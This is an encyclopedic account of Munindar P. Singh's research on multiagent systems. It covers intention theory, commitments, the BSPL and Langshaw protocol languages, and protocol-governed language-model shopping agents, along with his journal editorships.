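# Munindar P. Singh: career and work in multiagent systems

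## Doctoral work in Austin and industrial research at MCC

Munindar P. Singh is a computer scientist at North Carolina State University whose work spans artificial intelligence, software engineering and the ethics of computing. Since graduate school, he has studied how software built and run by different people can work together.

When an online shop sells a pair of boots, its ordering program looks for a courier, and a courier firm's dispatch program decides whether to accept the job. Each program is an *agent*, a software component that acts on behalf of a person or organisation and makes its own choices. The shop and the courier firm are the *principals*, the parties whom the agents represent and who answer for what the agents do. Together the two programs form a *multiagent system*, in which several agents interact without any one of them controlling the rest. The shop cannot look inside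 the courier's program and has no right to rewrite it, so dependable delivery has to come largely from the interactions between the two programs.

### Education and the dissertation

Singh earned a bachelor's degree in computer science and engineering from the Indian Institute of Technology, Delhi, in 1986. He then earned a master's degree (1988) and a doctorate (1993) at the University of Texas at Austin, according to his NC State profile, *Munindar Singh*. His interest in theories of action and intention began with Kurt Konolige, who invited him to the research institute SRI International for the summers of 1987 and 1988.

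Springer published a revised version of the dissertation as a book, *Multiagent Systems* (Singh, 1994), in its series of lecture notes in artificial intelligence. In the preface, Singh thanks two advisers: Nicholas Asher for listening to his proposals and pointing out their weaknesses, and E. Allen Emerson for connecting the work to distributed computing and to temporal logic, the logic of statements whose truth changes over time. Singh spent the summer of 1991 at DFKI, the German research centre for artificial intelligence, in Kaiserslautern. He attributes many of the differences between the dissertation and the book to readers' comments, and singles out Jürgen Müller for an extremely careful reading.

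### Intention and know-how

Singh begins the preface with three requirements for any practical distributed system, one whose parts run on separate computers. The parts must be heterogeneous, since organisations want to keep the systems they have paid for and add new technology piece by piece. They must be locally autonomous, because each owner has its own security needs and legal obligations. End users must also be able to predict and control the system. Parts that meet these requirements have to interact without relying on one another's internal workings. Singh complains that most research at the time dealt with how to format the data such parts exchange and neglected what the data meant.

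His remedy was to describe the parts as people describe each other, by what they intend and what they know how to do. In the book's opening chapter, also called *Multiagent Systems*, he uses the word "agent" more broadly than the definition above, for any system whose behaviour we understand better by ascribing beliefs and intentions to it. A cash machine is an agent in this sense, because it helps to say that it knows who the customer is but does not know how to approve an overdraft. Singh takes no position on whether the machine really has a mind. He wants descriptions that stay true when someone replaces the underlying program, so he has to give the everyday words exact meanings.

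The chapter *Technical Framework* describes the model, which consists of possible moments that can each have many futures. Singh calls a single course of events that follows a moment a *scenario*. Several agents act at once and together determine which scenario occurs, so an agent can rule out some scenarios but can seldom select a particular one.

Each agent follows a *strategy*, an abstract program such as "get the parcel into a van, then get it to the customer". In the chapter *Intentions*, an agent intends whatever necessarily follows from its carrying out its current strategy. In symbols:

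*x intends p* if and only if *x* has a strategy *Y* such that A(*x performs Y* → F *p*)

Here A means "on every scenario open at this moment" and F means "eventually". The courier's agent therefore intends the parcel to arrive, because it arrives on every scenario where the strategy succeeds. The agent does not intend to use the blue van if the white one would have done as well. Singh's own example is a person loading a photocopier, who has to pick up some particular ream of paper but never intended to pick up that one. Intending something does not guarantee that it will happen, because other agents may prevent every scenario in which the strategy works.

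Beliefs play no part in it either, so the theory avoids a well-known problem. A bomber pilot may intend to destroy a munitions plant and believe that the school next door will blow up too, without intending to destroy the school. Theories that tie intention closely to belief have trouble separating what the pilot intends from what he only expects. Singh's theory separates them, but its agents intend every *logical* consequence of what they intend. If having an operation entails a day in hospital, whoever intends the operation also intends the day in hospital. Singh calls this a shortcoming but accepts it, arguing that a designer looking at a system from outside cannot tell the two apart by any action the system might take.

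Know-how needs a more complex definition, because a changing world rarely lets an agent follow a fixed list of steps. The chapter *Know-How* starts from a tree of actions. The agent performs the first action, sees what has happened, and picks a branch to continue with. It has the *ability* to achieve *p* if some finite tree leads to *p* however the rest of the world behaves. Singh's example is a sailor who heads straight for the equator and then sets his sails according to the wind he finds there. He has the ability to reach his destination if, for each wind he might meet, some setting of the sails will get him the rest of the way. Know-how is ability plus the knowledge needed to choose the right branch. A courier that could reach the customer by one of two roads, but cannot find out which is open, has the ability but not the know-how. Singh points out that the definition of ability, taken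 alone, has the odd result that anyone is "able" to bring about the return of Halley's comet, since it will return anyway.

In the chapter *Combining Intentions and Know-How*, Singh proves that an agent which intends something and knows how to carry out its strategy will succeed. The proof requires the agent to choose actions that are safe according to its know-how and not to change strategy while the current one is working. Someone who intends to swim across a river will fail if he walks away from the bank, or if the only way he knows to cross is by the bridge. Singh argues that earlier theories got this seemingly obvious result wrong. His own definition of know-how requires success in *every* scenario, and he admits that by this standard he does not know how to drive to work, since the car might break down. He suggests considering only normal conditions, but leaves open how to define them.

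### When a message counts as satisfied

Agents also have to talk. The chapter *Communications* borrows from speech act theory, the branch of philosophy that treats utterances as actions, and asks of each kind of message what would have to happen for it to count as satisfied. Suppose the shop's agent asks the courier's agent to deliver a parcel. From the moment the message is complete, the condition is:

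(*the courier knows how to deliver the parcel* ∧ *the courier intends to deliver it*) U *the parcel has arrived*

The letter U stands for "until", so the parcel must arrive at some later time, and at every moment before that the courier must intend to deliver it and know how to. If the courier gives up and a neighbour happens to bring the parcel, the request has not been satisfied, even though the customer has her boots. The same holds if the only van breaks down for a day, leaving the courier unable to deliver, and the parcel later arrives by luck. Singh does, however, count the request as satisfied if the courier was willing and able throughout and the customer happens to meet the van halfway, because he does not require the hearer's own action to cause the result. He thought that requiring this would raise hard questions about what it is to have performed an action, for little gain.

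He treats the other kinds of message in the same fashion:

| Kind of message | Example | Counts as satisfied when |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | "The parcel is in the depot." | it is true at the time |
| Promise | "I will deliver the parcel." | the parcel arrives, and until then the speaker intends to deliver it and knows how |
| Permission | "You may leave the parcel outdoors." | the hearer makes use of it, by doing something that risks the parcel ending up outdoors |
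| Prohibition | "Do not leave the parcel outdoors." | the hearer never does anything that could cost it the power to prevent this |
| Declaration | "This parcel is now lost property." | saying so makes it so, and the speaker intended this and was in a position to bring it about |
| Question | "Where is the parcel?" | the hearer gives a true answer, having intended to and known how |

Designers can turn these conditions into rules. One of Singh's examples is that an agent should issue a request only to someone who has already promised to comply if asked. He finds this rule in the contract net, Davis and Smith's protocol for sharing out tasks. A manager calls for bids, contractors bid, the manager assigns the task to one of them, and that contractor reports the result. In Singh's analysis, a bid is a conditional promise ("if you give me the task, I will send you the result"), the assignment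 is a request, and the report is a statement. The call for bids is a request for a promise. The manager needs it because it knows too little about the contractors to assign the task directly to the right one. Singh can then show that the protocol works if at least one able contractor bids and the manager accepts at least one bid.

A message exchange between strangers is hard to check when it depends on their intentions. A shop can see whether a parcel arrived, but it can't see whether the courier intended all along to deliver it. Singh later turned from such private states to public commitments between the parties.

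### The dispute with Cohen and Levesque

Singh was trying to displace the theory of Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque. In *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment*, Cohen and Levesque (1990) looked for principles to govern the balance among an agent's beliefs, goals, actions and intentions by specifying when the agent may drop a goal. Their central idea is the *persistent goal*. An agent has a persistent goal when it believes that *p* is false, wants *p* to become true later, and will keep that goal until it believes either that *p* has come true or that *p* never will. An intention is a special kind of persistent goal. Other researchers built accounts of teamwork and communication on the theory, and it informed working multiagent software.

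While still at Texas, Singh argued in *Intentions, Commitments and Rationality* that an account of commitment has to fit the rationality of agents with limited powers, and that their account did not. He made his fullest criticism in a 1992 paper, which James Creel examines in detail in his 2005 master's thesis at Texas A&M University, *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*.

Singh's main target was a theorem linking persistence to results. Suppose an agent has a persistent goal, is never mistaken in believing it achieved, and does not come to think it impossible before giving it up. Cohen and Levesque also assume that no agent persists forever, so the agent must eventually drop the goal. It may do so only if it believes the goal is achieved or impossible. The second is ruled out, so it must believe the goal is achieved, and since it is never mistaken about this, the goal has been achieved.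 The argument does not require anyone to act. In the book, Singh summed up the lesson as "Fanaticism is no cure for incompetence." His example, as Creel quotes it, was a persistent goal that Helmut Kohl, then the German chancellor, should stand on top of Mount Everest. If Singh held that goal, never came to think it impossible and was never wrong about whether it had been achieved, the theorem implies that Kohl would get there, without trying and without knowing that anyone had wished it.

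Two further objections concern Cohen and Levesque's definition of intending an action. Under this definition, an agent can never intend the same action twice in a row, because it cannot have the goal of having done what it believes it has just done. It also cannot pursue two intentions at once unless it knows beforehand exactly how the steps of the two plans will interleave. In his book, Singh also criticized their method, saying they had built a particular policy for giving up intentions into the meaning of the word "intention".

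In *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007) accept the three formal objections and try to repair the theory. They give each intended action an expected outcome. A lumberjack can then intend one chop after another, because each is meant to cut deeper than the last. They also separate weak intentions, which are commitments without a settled plan, from strong ones, where the agent believes that what it is now doing will bring the result. An agent can hold many weak intentions at once and work out their order as it goes. To address the Everest problem, they assume that agents don't procrastinate forever. An agent that stays committed and does not come to think its goal impossible must eventually form a strong intention. Under their account, Kohl reaches the summit only if somebody acts on a plan and is right to believe that it will get him there.

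This answers the objections about repeated actions and simultaneous plans fairly cleanly. On the first objection, the repair gives Singh much of what he wanted. Being right that one's plan will work plays roughly the role of know-how in his theory, and persistence alone no longer guarantees anything. The new assumption is still strong, because it rules out by stipulation an agent who hopes for ever and never finds a plan. Creel and colleagues also concede that their agents, like the originals, believe all the logical consequences of their beliefs, an idealisation close to the one Singh accepted for intentions.

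### Carnot

Singh had won an argument about definitions but had not shown that anyone could build software with them. In the closing chapter, *Conclusions and Future Work*, he lists what was missing. Somebody has to construct the model of possible futures before any reasoning can start, which he calls an incredibly hard problem. He also had no efficient way to check a design against a specification, and few practical rules for designers. Michael Huhns, who wrote the foreword, asked for experiments in real environments to validate the theory, because results from small, controlled worlds would not scale up.

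Huhns was Singh's colleague at MCC, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, a company-funded research consortium in Austin. Academia Europaea's membership page, *Munindar Singh*, dates his post on the technical staff from December 1992. By his own account in the preface, however, MCC's artificial intelligence laboratory supported him from June 1989 to August 1990, and its Carnot project from September 1991 to May 1993, so he was working with Carnot more than a year before the staff appointment, while still finishing his doctorate. Singh writes that, of the people he met as a graduate student, he owed the most to Huhns, for keeping him thinking about multiagent systems.

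Carnot was meant to let new applications use many old databases at once and keep their contents consistent, without rewriting the old systems. Singh worked on its handling of *workflows*, the sets of linked tasks that make up a business process. *Automating Workflows for Service Provisioning* (Huhns and Singh, 1994) describes a trial with one of MCC's clients, an unnamed telecommunications company. The company took more than two weeks to set up one kind of digital line between two points, a job that involved 48 operations, 23 of them manual, on 16 database systems. Newer competitors without old mainframes could set up lines faster, and the goal was to cut the time to under two hours.

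The standard way to keep several databases in step is to make them all wait: each reports that it is ready, and none makes its change permanent until all have done so. Most commercial databases gave outsiders no access to that "ready" state, and the method is slow over a network in any case. Huhns and Singh therefore let each task finish on its own, and undid or repaired things afterwards if another task failed. People had been doing this by hand. The prototype gave the work to four agents:

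1. A *graphical interaction agent* helped a clerk fill in the order form, checked the entries against the databases, and consulted inventories to estimate when the line would be ready.
2. A *scheduling agent* drew up a plan on the assumption that every task would succeed, running as many tasks side by side as their order allowed.
3. A *schedule processing agent* carried out the plan on the old systems and kept different orders from interfering with each other.
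4. A *schedule repairing agent* gave advice when something went wrong: restart the task, abort it, clean up after it, or compensate for a change already made.

The response to a failure depended on what the tasks meant to the business. If the system could find no capacity for the line, it cancelled the order and stopped the billing. If the billing failed but the line was available, the order went ahead and the system tried the billing again later. Planning for success and repairing on failure also kept the original schedule small, because nobody had to specify every possible failure in advance.

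The prototype met the first demand in Singh's preface literally. The company's old programs ran unchanged underneath, and the interaction agent, which worked on different principles from the expert-system software around it, could take part because it followed a simple protocol for exchanging messages. The prototype tested the demand for autonomy less, because all four agents came from one design team and served one company, so they did not represent parties with different interests. The paper also does not use the formal apparatus of intentions and know-how.

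Huhns and Singh called the system a proof of concept that was not fit to deploy as it stood. They listed improved turnaround time among its benefits but gave no measured figure to compare with the two-hour goal. A new version was being prepared for one switching centre, with the others to follow if it went well, but business constraints ruled out the Lisp code they had written for the original. They added that parts of the original system had not needed artificial intelligence, though AI techniques had made it quick to build. They expected AI in such applications to take a "more mundane" form than its inventors had imagined.

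Singh left MCC for NC State in August 1995. He and Huhns continued to work together, editing the collection *Readings in Agents* (1998) and writing the textbook *Service-Oriented Computing* (2005).

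## Research at NC State: commitments and interaction protocols

Singh started at NC State as an assistant professor and became an associate professor with tenure in August 2000. He has been a full professor since May 2003.

### Why the meaning of a message should be public

In his doctoral work, Singh had defined the success of a message partly by what the speaker or hearer intends. In December 1998 he argued in the magazine *IEEE Computer* that a standard for agent communication could not be based on such private states. The article, *Agent Communication Languages: Rethinking the Principles*, later won an award for influential papers.

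The approach he attacked had good reasons behind it. KQML (Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language), the main attempt at a shared language for agents, had split into dialects, so agents from different projects could not interpret each other's messages. Many researchers blamed the lack of exact definitions. Arcol, a language developed by France Télécom, supplied them. For example, an Arcol agent may *inform* another that it is raining only if it believes this and can establish that the other does not. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body, based its draft standard on Arcol. FIPA made its definitions binding on anyone who implemented them and kept them in one public registry, so that developers did not have to invent their own. Definitions in terms of belief also suited the way many researchers built agents, as programs with explicit beliefs, goals and plans.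 Arcol was originally used for conversations between a program and a single human user, where it was reasonable to assume that both sides were sincere and helpful.

Singh's main complaint was that nobody could test whether an agent obeyed such a standard. A shop cannot see what a courier's agent believes or intends. Most programs contain no list of beliefs to inspect, and two programs with the same list may still act differently because the rest of their code differs. The shop therefore has only the designer's word that the agent complies. Singh wrote that, on this view, a designer could make any program compliant by inserting the comment "This program is correct."

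He also thought the definitions ruled out ordinary business talk. A buyer who ends a negotiation with "Okay, so the price is $5" is repeating what both sides already believe, which Arcol does not allow. People don't need to read each other's minds because they rely on conventions. A bidder at Sotheby's, for example, owes the price whether or not he meant to pay. Singh wanted agents to work the same way. Under this approach, called *public semantics*, a message would mean whatever it changed between the parties, and an outsider could check this from the messages without seeing anyone's code. A follow-up, *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, again rejected definitions based on beliefs and intentions, because nobody can determine these uniformly for independently designed agents.

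The argument is very strong for open markets, where programs interact with unfamiliar programs. It is weaker when one team writes all the agents in a language such as AgentSpeak, which stores beliefs as data that the team can look up. Singh did not object to designers using beliefs and intentions inside their own agents, and in 1998 he still hoped to combine his earlier satisfaction conditions with public commitments. According to his NC State biography, he originated public semantics.

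### A book sale as a commitment

Singh's public counterpart to an intention is the *commitment*, which has four parts:

C(debtor, creditor, condition, result)

The debtor owes the creditor the result if the condition comes to hold. Suppose a bookshop offers Alice a novel for $12, with delivery by Friday:

| Event | What the shop owes Alice afterwards |
|---|---|
| The shop makes the offer | C(shop, Alice, *Alice pays $12*, *the novel arrives by Friday*): the novel, if she pays |
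| Alice pays | C(shop, Alice, *true*, *the novel arrives by Friday*): the novel, with no further condition |
| The novel arrives on Thursday | Nothing, because the shop has discharged the commitment |
| Or: Friday passes without the novel | The shop has violated the commitment, and Alice can hold it to account |

If Alice never pays, the shop owes her nothing. Anyone who has seen the messages and knows whether the book arrived can work out what each party owes, even if the shop never intended to send it. Without the deadline, the shop could always reply that the book was on its way. A commitment establishes who is in breach, but it cannot force the shop to deliver. In the 1998 article, agents can cancel commitments, subject to further commitments about when they may do so. For example, a shop might be allowed to cancel a sale only if it refunds the money.

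Designers usually wrote a protocol as a fixed sequence: the customer asks for a price, the merchant quotes one, the customer accepts, and so on. Singh and his doctoral student Pınar Yolum instead specified a protocol by how each message changes the parties' commitments. They published the idea in 2001 as "commitment machines" and applied it to NetBill, a protocol for buying digital goods online. In the fixed sequence, the merchant can't quote a price until the customer asks. The commitment approach allows an unrequested quote because it creates the same conditional commitment as a requested one. It also allows the merchant to send the goods first and trust the customer to pay.

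Yolum and Singh's version of NetBill inspired a protocol in Singh's *Information-Driven Interaction-Oriented Programming* (2011) that either side can start. The seller can send any number of quotes and the buyer any number of acceptances, and the deal proceeds once both have committed to the same item at the same price. Yolum and Singh also allowed *digressions*, in which an agent temporarily departs from the expected steps and later rejoins the protocol.

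### Keeping two records in agreement

This flexibility depends on both parties knowing which commitments exist. Suppose the shop withdraws its offer while Alice's payment is on its way. Alice believes the shop owes her a novel because she paid before she heard of the withdrawal, while the shop believes it owes nothing because it withdrew before any money arrived. They disagree even though neither has lied or broken a rule. Public meaning therefore seems to need a single shared record, and independent businesses may have no one they trust to keep it.

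Amit Chopra, now at Lancaster University in England, worked on this problem as Singh's doctoral student at NC State and still writes regularly with him. In *Multiagent Commitment Alignment*, Chopra and Singh (2009) pointed out that agents can come to disagree simply because the system is distributed, and that earlier work had mostly ignored the problem or assumed it away. They count two agents as *aligned* if the debtor recognises every commitment that the creditor infers. The creditor need not recognise every commitment that the debtor infers, since it does little harm if the shop thinks it owes Alice a book she is not expecting.

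In his dissertation, *Commitment Alignment*, Chopra traced misalignment to three causes. Agents send messages whenever they like, so messages can cross. One agent may know of an event that the other has not heard about. Designers may also give the same message different meanings. To deal with crossed messages and missing information, Chopra redefined the operations on commitments, specified which messages carry out each operation, and required agents to pass on vital information. For instance, if Alice pays through a bank, someone has to tell the shop that its commitment is now unconditional. He proved that agents following these rules stay aligned despite both problems. For differences in meaning, he devised a procedure that compares the agents' interfaces.

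Each party can therefore keep its own record instead of sharing one, and the rules make the two records agree on what the debtor owes. But the early results relied on messages from one agent to another arriving in the order they were sent. They also guaranteed agreement only when no message was in transit, which may never happen in a busy system. Commitments from separate transactions could interfere with each other. If one party falsely denies having received a message, alignment does not settle the dispute, and the parties need evidence such as signed receipts.

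In *Correctness Properties for Multiagent Systems*, Singh and Chopra (2009) developed these ideas into a general account of correctness, in which agents can work together if their commitments align, and an agent complies if it discharges its own commitments.

### BSPL: ordering messages by information

Commitments give messages a meaning but do not specify which message an agent may send at a given moment. Singh addressed this in a 2011 paper with BSPL, the Blindingly Simple Protocol Language. A BSPL protocol lists the messages and marks each item of information in them as *in*, if the sender must already know it, or *out*, if the sender produces it by sending the message. The protocol does not specify the order of messages separately.

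Chopra, Christie and Singh (2025), in *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols*, illustrate the language with a purchase that has only three messages:

| Message | From → to | In (already known) | Out (newly produced) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | buyer → seller | – | ID, item |
| Shipment | seller → buyer | ID, item | status |
| Payment | buyer → seller | ID, item | paid |

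An agent may send a message if it knows every *in* item and does not yet know any *out* item. At the start nobody knows an ID or an item, so only the buyer can act, by sending a request. The buyer may then pay at any time, and the seller may ship as soon as it has learned the ID and the item. Payment and shipment can happen in either order, and may cross on the way. The seller can ship if the payment arrives before the request, because the payment also carries the ID and the item. If each sending and each receipt counts as a step, the protocol can run to completion in 12 different orders, and the designer did not have to list any of them.

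The ID is the protocol's *key*, which distinguishes one purchase from another. Within one purchase, each item can have only one value, and that value never changes, so a duplicate message does no harm.

A designer imposes a stricter message order by adding an item of information. In Singh's example of a fast-food restaurant, where customers pay before they eat, payment produces a token that delivery needs as an *in* item. Similarly, if "accept" and "reject" both produce the buyer's response, the buyer can send only one of them, because after sending either it already knows the response.

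Singh (2025) explains the reason for this design in his course slides, *Social Computing and Decentralized AI*. A script that directs each step is natural inside one program, but it cannot work between independent parties, which exchange information but do not control each other. Commitments can also be added on top of BSPL. In one of the examples from 2011, an insurer that sends a message issuing a policy thereby commits to handling each claim the customer submits under it. The policy number and the claim together form the key, so one policy can cover many claims.

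*Splee* (Chopra, Christie and Singh, 2017) extended BSPL so that an agent can send a message to several recipients at once and the parties can decide who plays which role while the protocol is running.

### Finding faults before anyone writes an agent

The same freedom makes it possible to write a protocol that contradicts itself. Singh (2012), in *Semantics and Verification of Information-Based Protocols*, gives an example he calls Abrupt Cancel:

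| Message | From → to | In | Out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | buyer → seller | – | ID, item |
| Cancel | buyer → seller | ID, item | outcome |
| Goods | seller → buyer | ID, item | outcome |

After the order, the buyer may cancel while the seller is sending the goods. Each sets the outcome before learning that the other has done so, and the purchase ends up with two outcomes. Both have obeyed the rule about *in* and *out* items, which concerns only what the sender knows, so the fault is in the protocol. One fix would be to let the buyer request a cancellation, but only the seller would set the outcome, either by agreeing or by sending the goods.

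Singh defined three properties that a program can check. A protocol is *enactable* if it can be completed in at least one way. It is *safe* if no run can give the same item two values. It is *live* if the parties can still complete it whatever they have done so far. Abrupt Cancel is enactable and live but not safe. Another of his examples is a purchase protocol with the message telling the shipper where to deliver removed. It is still enactable, because the buyer can complete it by rejecting the offer. It is not live, because once the buyer accepts, the shipper never learns the address and nobody can finish the purchase.

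Singh's program checks safety by turning the protocol into logical constraints, such as "if the seller sends the goods, it already knew the ID and the item". It then adds the claim that agents send two messages that set the same item, and uses a standard logic solver to test whether the constraints and the claim can all be true together. If they can, the protocol is unsafe. Singh checked FIPA's request protocol this way. Checking all the properties took 207 constraints, compared with 29 for Abrupt Cancel.

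The method catches faults that a designer might dismiss as unrealistic. In one variant, a buyer can both accept and reject the same offer, and the rejection and the later delivery each set the outcome. Singh argues that the protocol has to exclude this, even though no sensible buyer would do it, because the protocol is the only constraint on agents whose inner workings nobody else controls.

A later tool, Tango, treats orderings as the same if they differ only in irrelevant ways. For the three-message purchase, it reduces the 12 complete orders to a single case and finishes each check in about a millisecond. Chopra and colleagues also tested it on a faulty version in which the shipment message sets "paid" instead of "status". Tango detected that both parties could set "paid" and found a run that could never finish because no message set the status. These checks cover only the protocol. They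 cannot make a seller ship, and they do not test whether a price is sensible or whether anyone keeps a commitment.

### Protocols for language-model agents

By 2025 Chopra and colleagues had a set of tools for BSPL, including one that lists the messages a programmer's agent may currently send and another that handles lost messages. They also admitted that BSPL was rather like an assembly language, because designers had to add items purely for coordination, such as the "response" that separates accepting from rejecting.

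Their newer language, Langshaw, hides much of this. It also offers another way to handle two parties who want to set the same value, by ranking their authority over it. *Peach* (Chopra, Christie and Singh, 2026) describes a purchase in which the seller outranks the buyer on price. If both try to set the price at once, the seller's quote succeeds and the buyer's acceptance fails, but the buyer can then accept the quoted price. Peach is a way of programming agents for Langshaw protocols so that the same decision-making code can run with either a central record or separate records linked by direct messages.

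Interest in agents built on large language models has given this work a new application. In *Strabo*, Christie, Singh and Chopra (2026) used Langshaw to rewrite the checkout part of the Universal Commerce Protocol, a Google-led standard that lets AI agents shop online. The standard describes its messages through data formats, prose and examples. Rewriting it revealed an unstated assumption that the customer's agent must wait for a reply to each operation before starting the next. Otherwise, an instruction to complete the purchase could arrive before a change to the basket, and the merchant would process the wrong order.

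Christie and colleagues' agent completed checkouts with Google's sample merchant server through a translation program. The agent took 97 lines of code and the translator 163, compared with 915 for Google's sample client. In their simplest version, values never change, so a customer who alters the basket has to cancel the checkout and start another. An observer therefore cannot tell a revision from a real cancellation. The test also used a central server and covered only two of the standard's four roles, and they present it as a demonstration of feasibility.

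*Ahoy* (Joshi, Singh and Chopra, 2026) lets a language model play the roles in a protocol. The model receives an explanation of BSPL, the protocol, the user's goal and a list of the messages it may currently send. It chooses a message and fills in the new information, and ordinary software checks the result before sending it. Using Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5, the agent bought a pen for $4 when another seller wanted $5. It chose express delivery for a user in a hurry and standard delivery for one who wanted the cheapest option. It also acted as a buyer in one protocol and a merchant in another at the same time, exchanging 20 messages without mixing up their details.

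The checking software never had to reject a message in the tests Joshi and colleagues report. This is weak evidence that the model could follow a protocol unaided, because it saw only permitted messages. The tests also included only a few runs, with one model and no comparison with other methods. But the design does not require the model to follow the protocol unaided, because software enforces the protocol while the model decides what to buy and at what price.

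Joshi and colleagues criticise Agent2Agent, a widely adopted protocol developed by Google, for reducing all communication to the delegation of tasks. One company's agent cannot simply hand work to another company's agent, which may refuse or want to negotiate. Outside Singh's group, *Beyond Message Passing* (2026) surveyed 18 agent communication protocols and found that most focus more on establishing a connection and agreeing on a format than on meaning.

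Capable language models can often guess what a message means from its context, but relying on those guesses instead of formal meanings is risky. Chopra and colleagues give the example of a "quote", which may be the last price on a stock exchange or an offer to sell. Only the offer creates a commitment. Even if a model guesses correctly nearly every time, a sale requires both sides to interpret the message the same way, and resolving a later dispute requires showing what it meant. Industry has so far mostly done without formal protocols, and Chopra and colleagues acknowledge that their field needs common standards before practitioners will adopt its methods.

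### Students and patents

Several of Singh's co-authors began as his students. Christie (2022), in *Information-based Decentralized Systems*, developed methods for verifying and building such systems as a doctoral student at NC State. Singh chaired Christie's committee, and Chopra was its external member. Singh's 2026 NC State biography lists 34 doctoral and 41 master's graduates under his direction and 45 US patents on which he is an inventor. In 2017 Facebook bought a portfolio of 35 of these patents, covering mobile services.

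## Editorships, fellowships and awards

Singh spent ten years as editor-in-chief of two periodicals on Internet technology while doing research at NC State. An editor-in-chief decides which topics a periodical covers within its charter, who joins its editorial board and how it handles submissions.

### IEEE Internet Computing

*IEEE Internet Computing* is a magazine for engineers that first appeared in January 1997. Singh was on its original editorial board and was associate editor-in-chief during 1998. The publications board of the IEEE Computer Society then appointed him to succeed Charles Petrie, the first editor, for a two-year term beginning on 1 November 1998. His early appointees to the editorial board included Li Gong, who managed the security and network group at Sun Microsystems' Java division, and Fred Douglis, head of distributed systems research at AT&T Labs. Under Singh, the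 magazine accepted articles of up to 6,000 words and preferred applications that were already in use and had hard results over prototypes.

Singh stayed for about twice the original term. His *Curriculum Vitae* dates the editorship from January 1999 to December 2002, and his last column as editor, *From the Editor in Chief: Who You Gonna Call?* (2002), ran in the November/December issue. Robert Filman, his deputy throughout, succeeded him. dblp's *IEEE Internet Computing, Volume 7, 2003* lists Filman's first column as editor in the March/April 2003 issue. Filman held the post until late 2006, when he published a farewell column, *From the Editor in Chief: Define-Valedictory* (2006).

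### The "Being Interactive" columns

Singh called his editor's column "Being Interactive" and used it to bring his research interests to working engineers. In January 1999 he complained that people still designed software for isolated activities, even though the Internet needed interaction and had the technology for it. He wrote that buying a book online consisted of a query and a response, and that a web document was a long monologue, whatever its reader wanted to know. He imagined a document about the weather around Raleigh that could present the same argument as temperature ranges, magazine excerpts or video, depending on the reader's interests and connection.

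In the spring of 2000, Singh wrote about programs that shop for their owners. If a refrigerator orders the ingredients for a special recipe and the usual grocer has run out of one, it has to try another shop or accept a substitute, and the programs on both sides must be able to make contracts and keep them. The owner therefore has to trust the refrigerator, which Singh distinguished from having it secure. Security establishes who a party is and what it may do, while trust concerns whether it picks the right action from those it may take. A refrigerator can order milk too late, or a grocer can recommend the brand with the best profit margin, without breaching any security rule.

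Singh valued partners that hold themselves to a higher standard than their contracts require. He also valued those that look out for others, for instance by cancelling an order as soon as they know they won't need it. If he could find neither, he would settle for a rational partner, because others can predict what it will do and persuade it that helping them serves its own interest.

Programs that shop now exist, including those that Christie and colleagues and Joshi and colleagues tested. The 1999 complaint still applies to many of the protocols such agents use to communicate. *Beyond Message Passing* found that these protocols mostly treat meaning as secondary.

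The column for November/December 2001, *Privacy and Open Services*, dealt with mobile phones. Telephone companies had traditionally written all their own services. Singh explained that they now wanted outside developers, who understood small markets better and would bear the risk of failure. Regulators in the United States and elsewhere were also requiring the companies to locate emergency callers. Once a company had paid for the equipment to do this, it could also use it to sell location-based services.

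Singh called this combination a "recipe for disaster". A customer who opts in to a mailing list risks minor annoyance, but one who opts in to a location service gives an outside firm accurate, live information about where she is, and that information can leak even if the firm follows its published privacy policy. The telephone company would then face a massive liability. Singh judged that such worries outweighed the benefits of personalised and open services, at least in the United States. However, he didn't want to return to closed networks, and wrote that technical solutions could remove the trade-off between personalisation and privacy.

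Mobile services became valuable despite the worries, as Facebook's purchase of Singh's patents suggests. Technical solutions have been slower to come, and Singh was evidently still looking for them. NC State lists a $458,000 National Science Foundation grant, running from 2019 to 2024, for work on automated contracts that avoid unnecessary information sharing between the parties.

In May 2002 he turned to *Web services*, programs that other programs can call over the Web. The World Wide Web Consortium was promoting a "Semantic Web", in which machine-readable labels would tell programs what the data on a page meant. In *The Pragmatic Web* (2002), Singh argued that labels fixed in advance capture only part of the meaning. He borrowed a distinction from the study of signs:

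| Level | What it covers | Example: a warehouse's stock list |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | structure | the tags around each entry |
| Semantics | meaning based on structure | the tags denote an inventory of parts |
| Pragmatics | meaning that depends on context | when someone took the inventory, and what has changed the stock since |

Context matters most when a business combines several services. Airlines can easily bypass a travel agent who sells only flights by selling directly to the public, but an agent who assembles package tours is much harder to replace. This argument refined one from an earlier column, *The End of the Supply Chain?* (1999), in which Singh suggested that middlemen might be losing their advantages, though he expected that portals and marketplaces that gather information would still be needed.

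Designers at the time described a service as a list of operations that a customer's program could call. Singh objected that real customers change their orders and return faulty goods, so a description had to cover the whole exchange, in which either side might take the initiative. He also doubted that a central registry could match customers with providers, since it has no dealings with either and so no basis for judging whom to trust. He advised designers to start with what the customer needs, and to model the processes that produce data before modelling the data. He also advised them to specify how services interact before deciding how to represent information, much as he and Yolum had done with commitment machines the year before.

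Combining services did become a busy research topic. The magazine's 2003 volume, as listed by dblp, has articles on it in both January and September, but this is weak evidence about the wider field because Singh had only just stopped editing the magazine. His complaint about lists of operations closely resembles a more recent objection, by Joshi and colleagues including Singh himself, that Agent2Agent covers only delegation. The resemblance is therefore better evidence that Singh has kept his view than that others have adopted it.

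### Later editorships

From December 2012 to November 2018, Singh edited *ACM Transactions on Internet Technology*, a research journal of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). He served two consecutive terms, succeeding Patrick McDaniel and preceding Ling Liu, according to ACM's *Journals and Magazines EiCs*. ACM expects its editors to adapt their journals as their fields change, as well as keep them running, according to ACM SIGWEB's *ACM Transactions on the Web Editor in Chief Call for Nominations*, which concerns a sister journal.

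According to his NC State biography, Singh used his two editorships to find and support new research communities. He also recruited many associate and guest editors, including several women and first-time editors. His special issues give an idea of these communities. He edited an issue on agents for *IEEE Internet Computing* in 1997, the magazine's first year. In 2010 he and Vinton Cerf, one of the designers of the Internet's basic protocols, edited a collection of predictions about the Internet. Since 2020 he has run a regular department on Internet ethics with his former student Pradeep Murukannaiah, and in 2021 he co-edited an issue on AI ethics and accountability. The subjects are close to his own research, and his co-editors have often been former students or long-standing collaborators such as Huhns, so this work has also helped people he already worked with.

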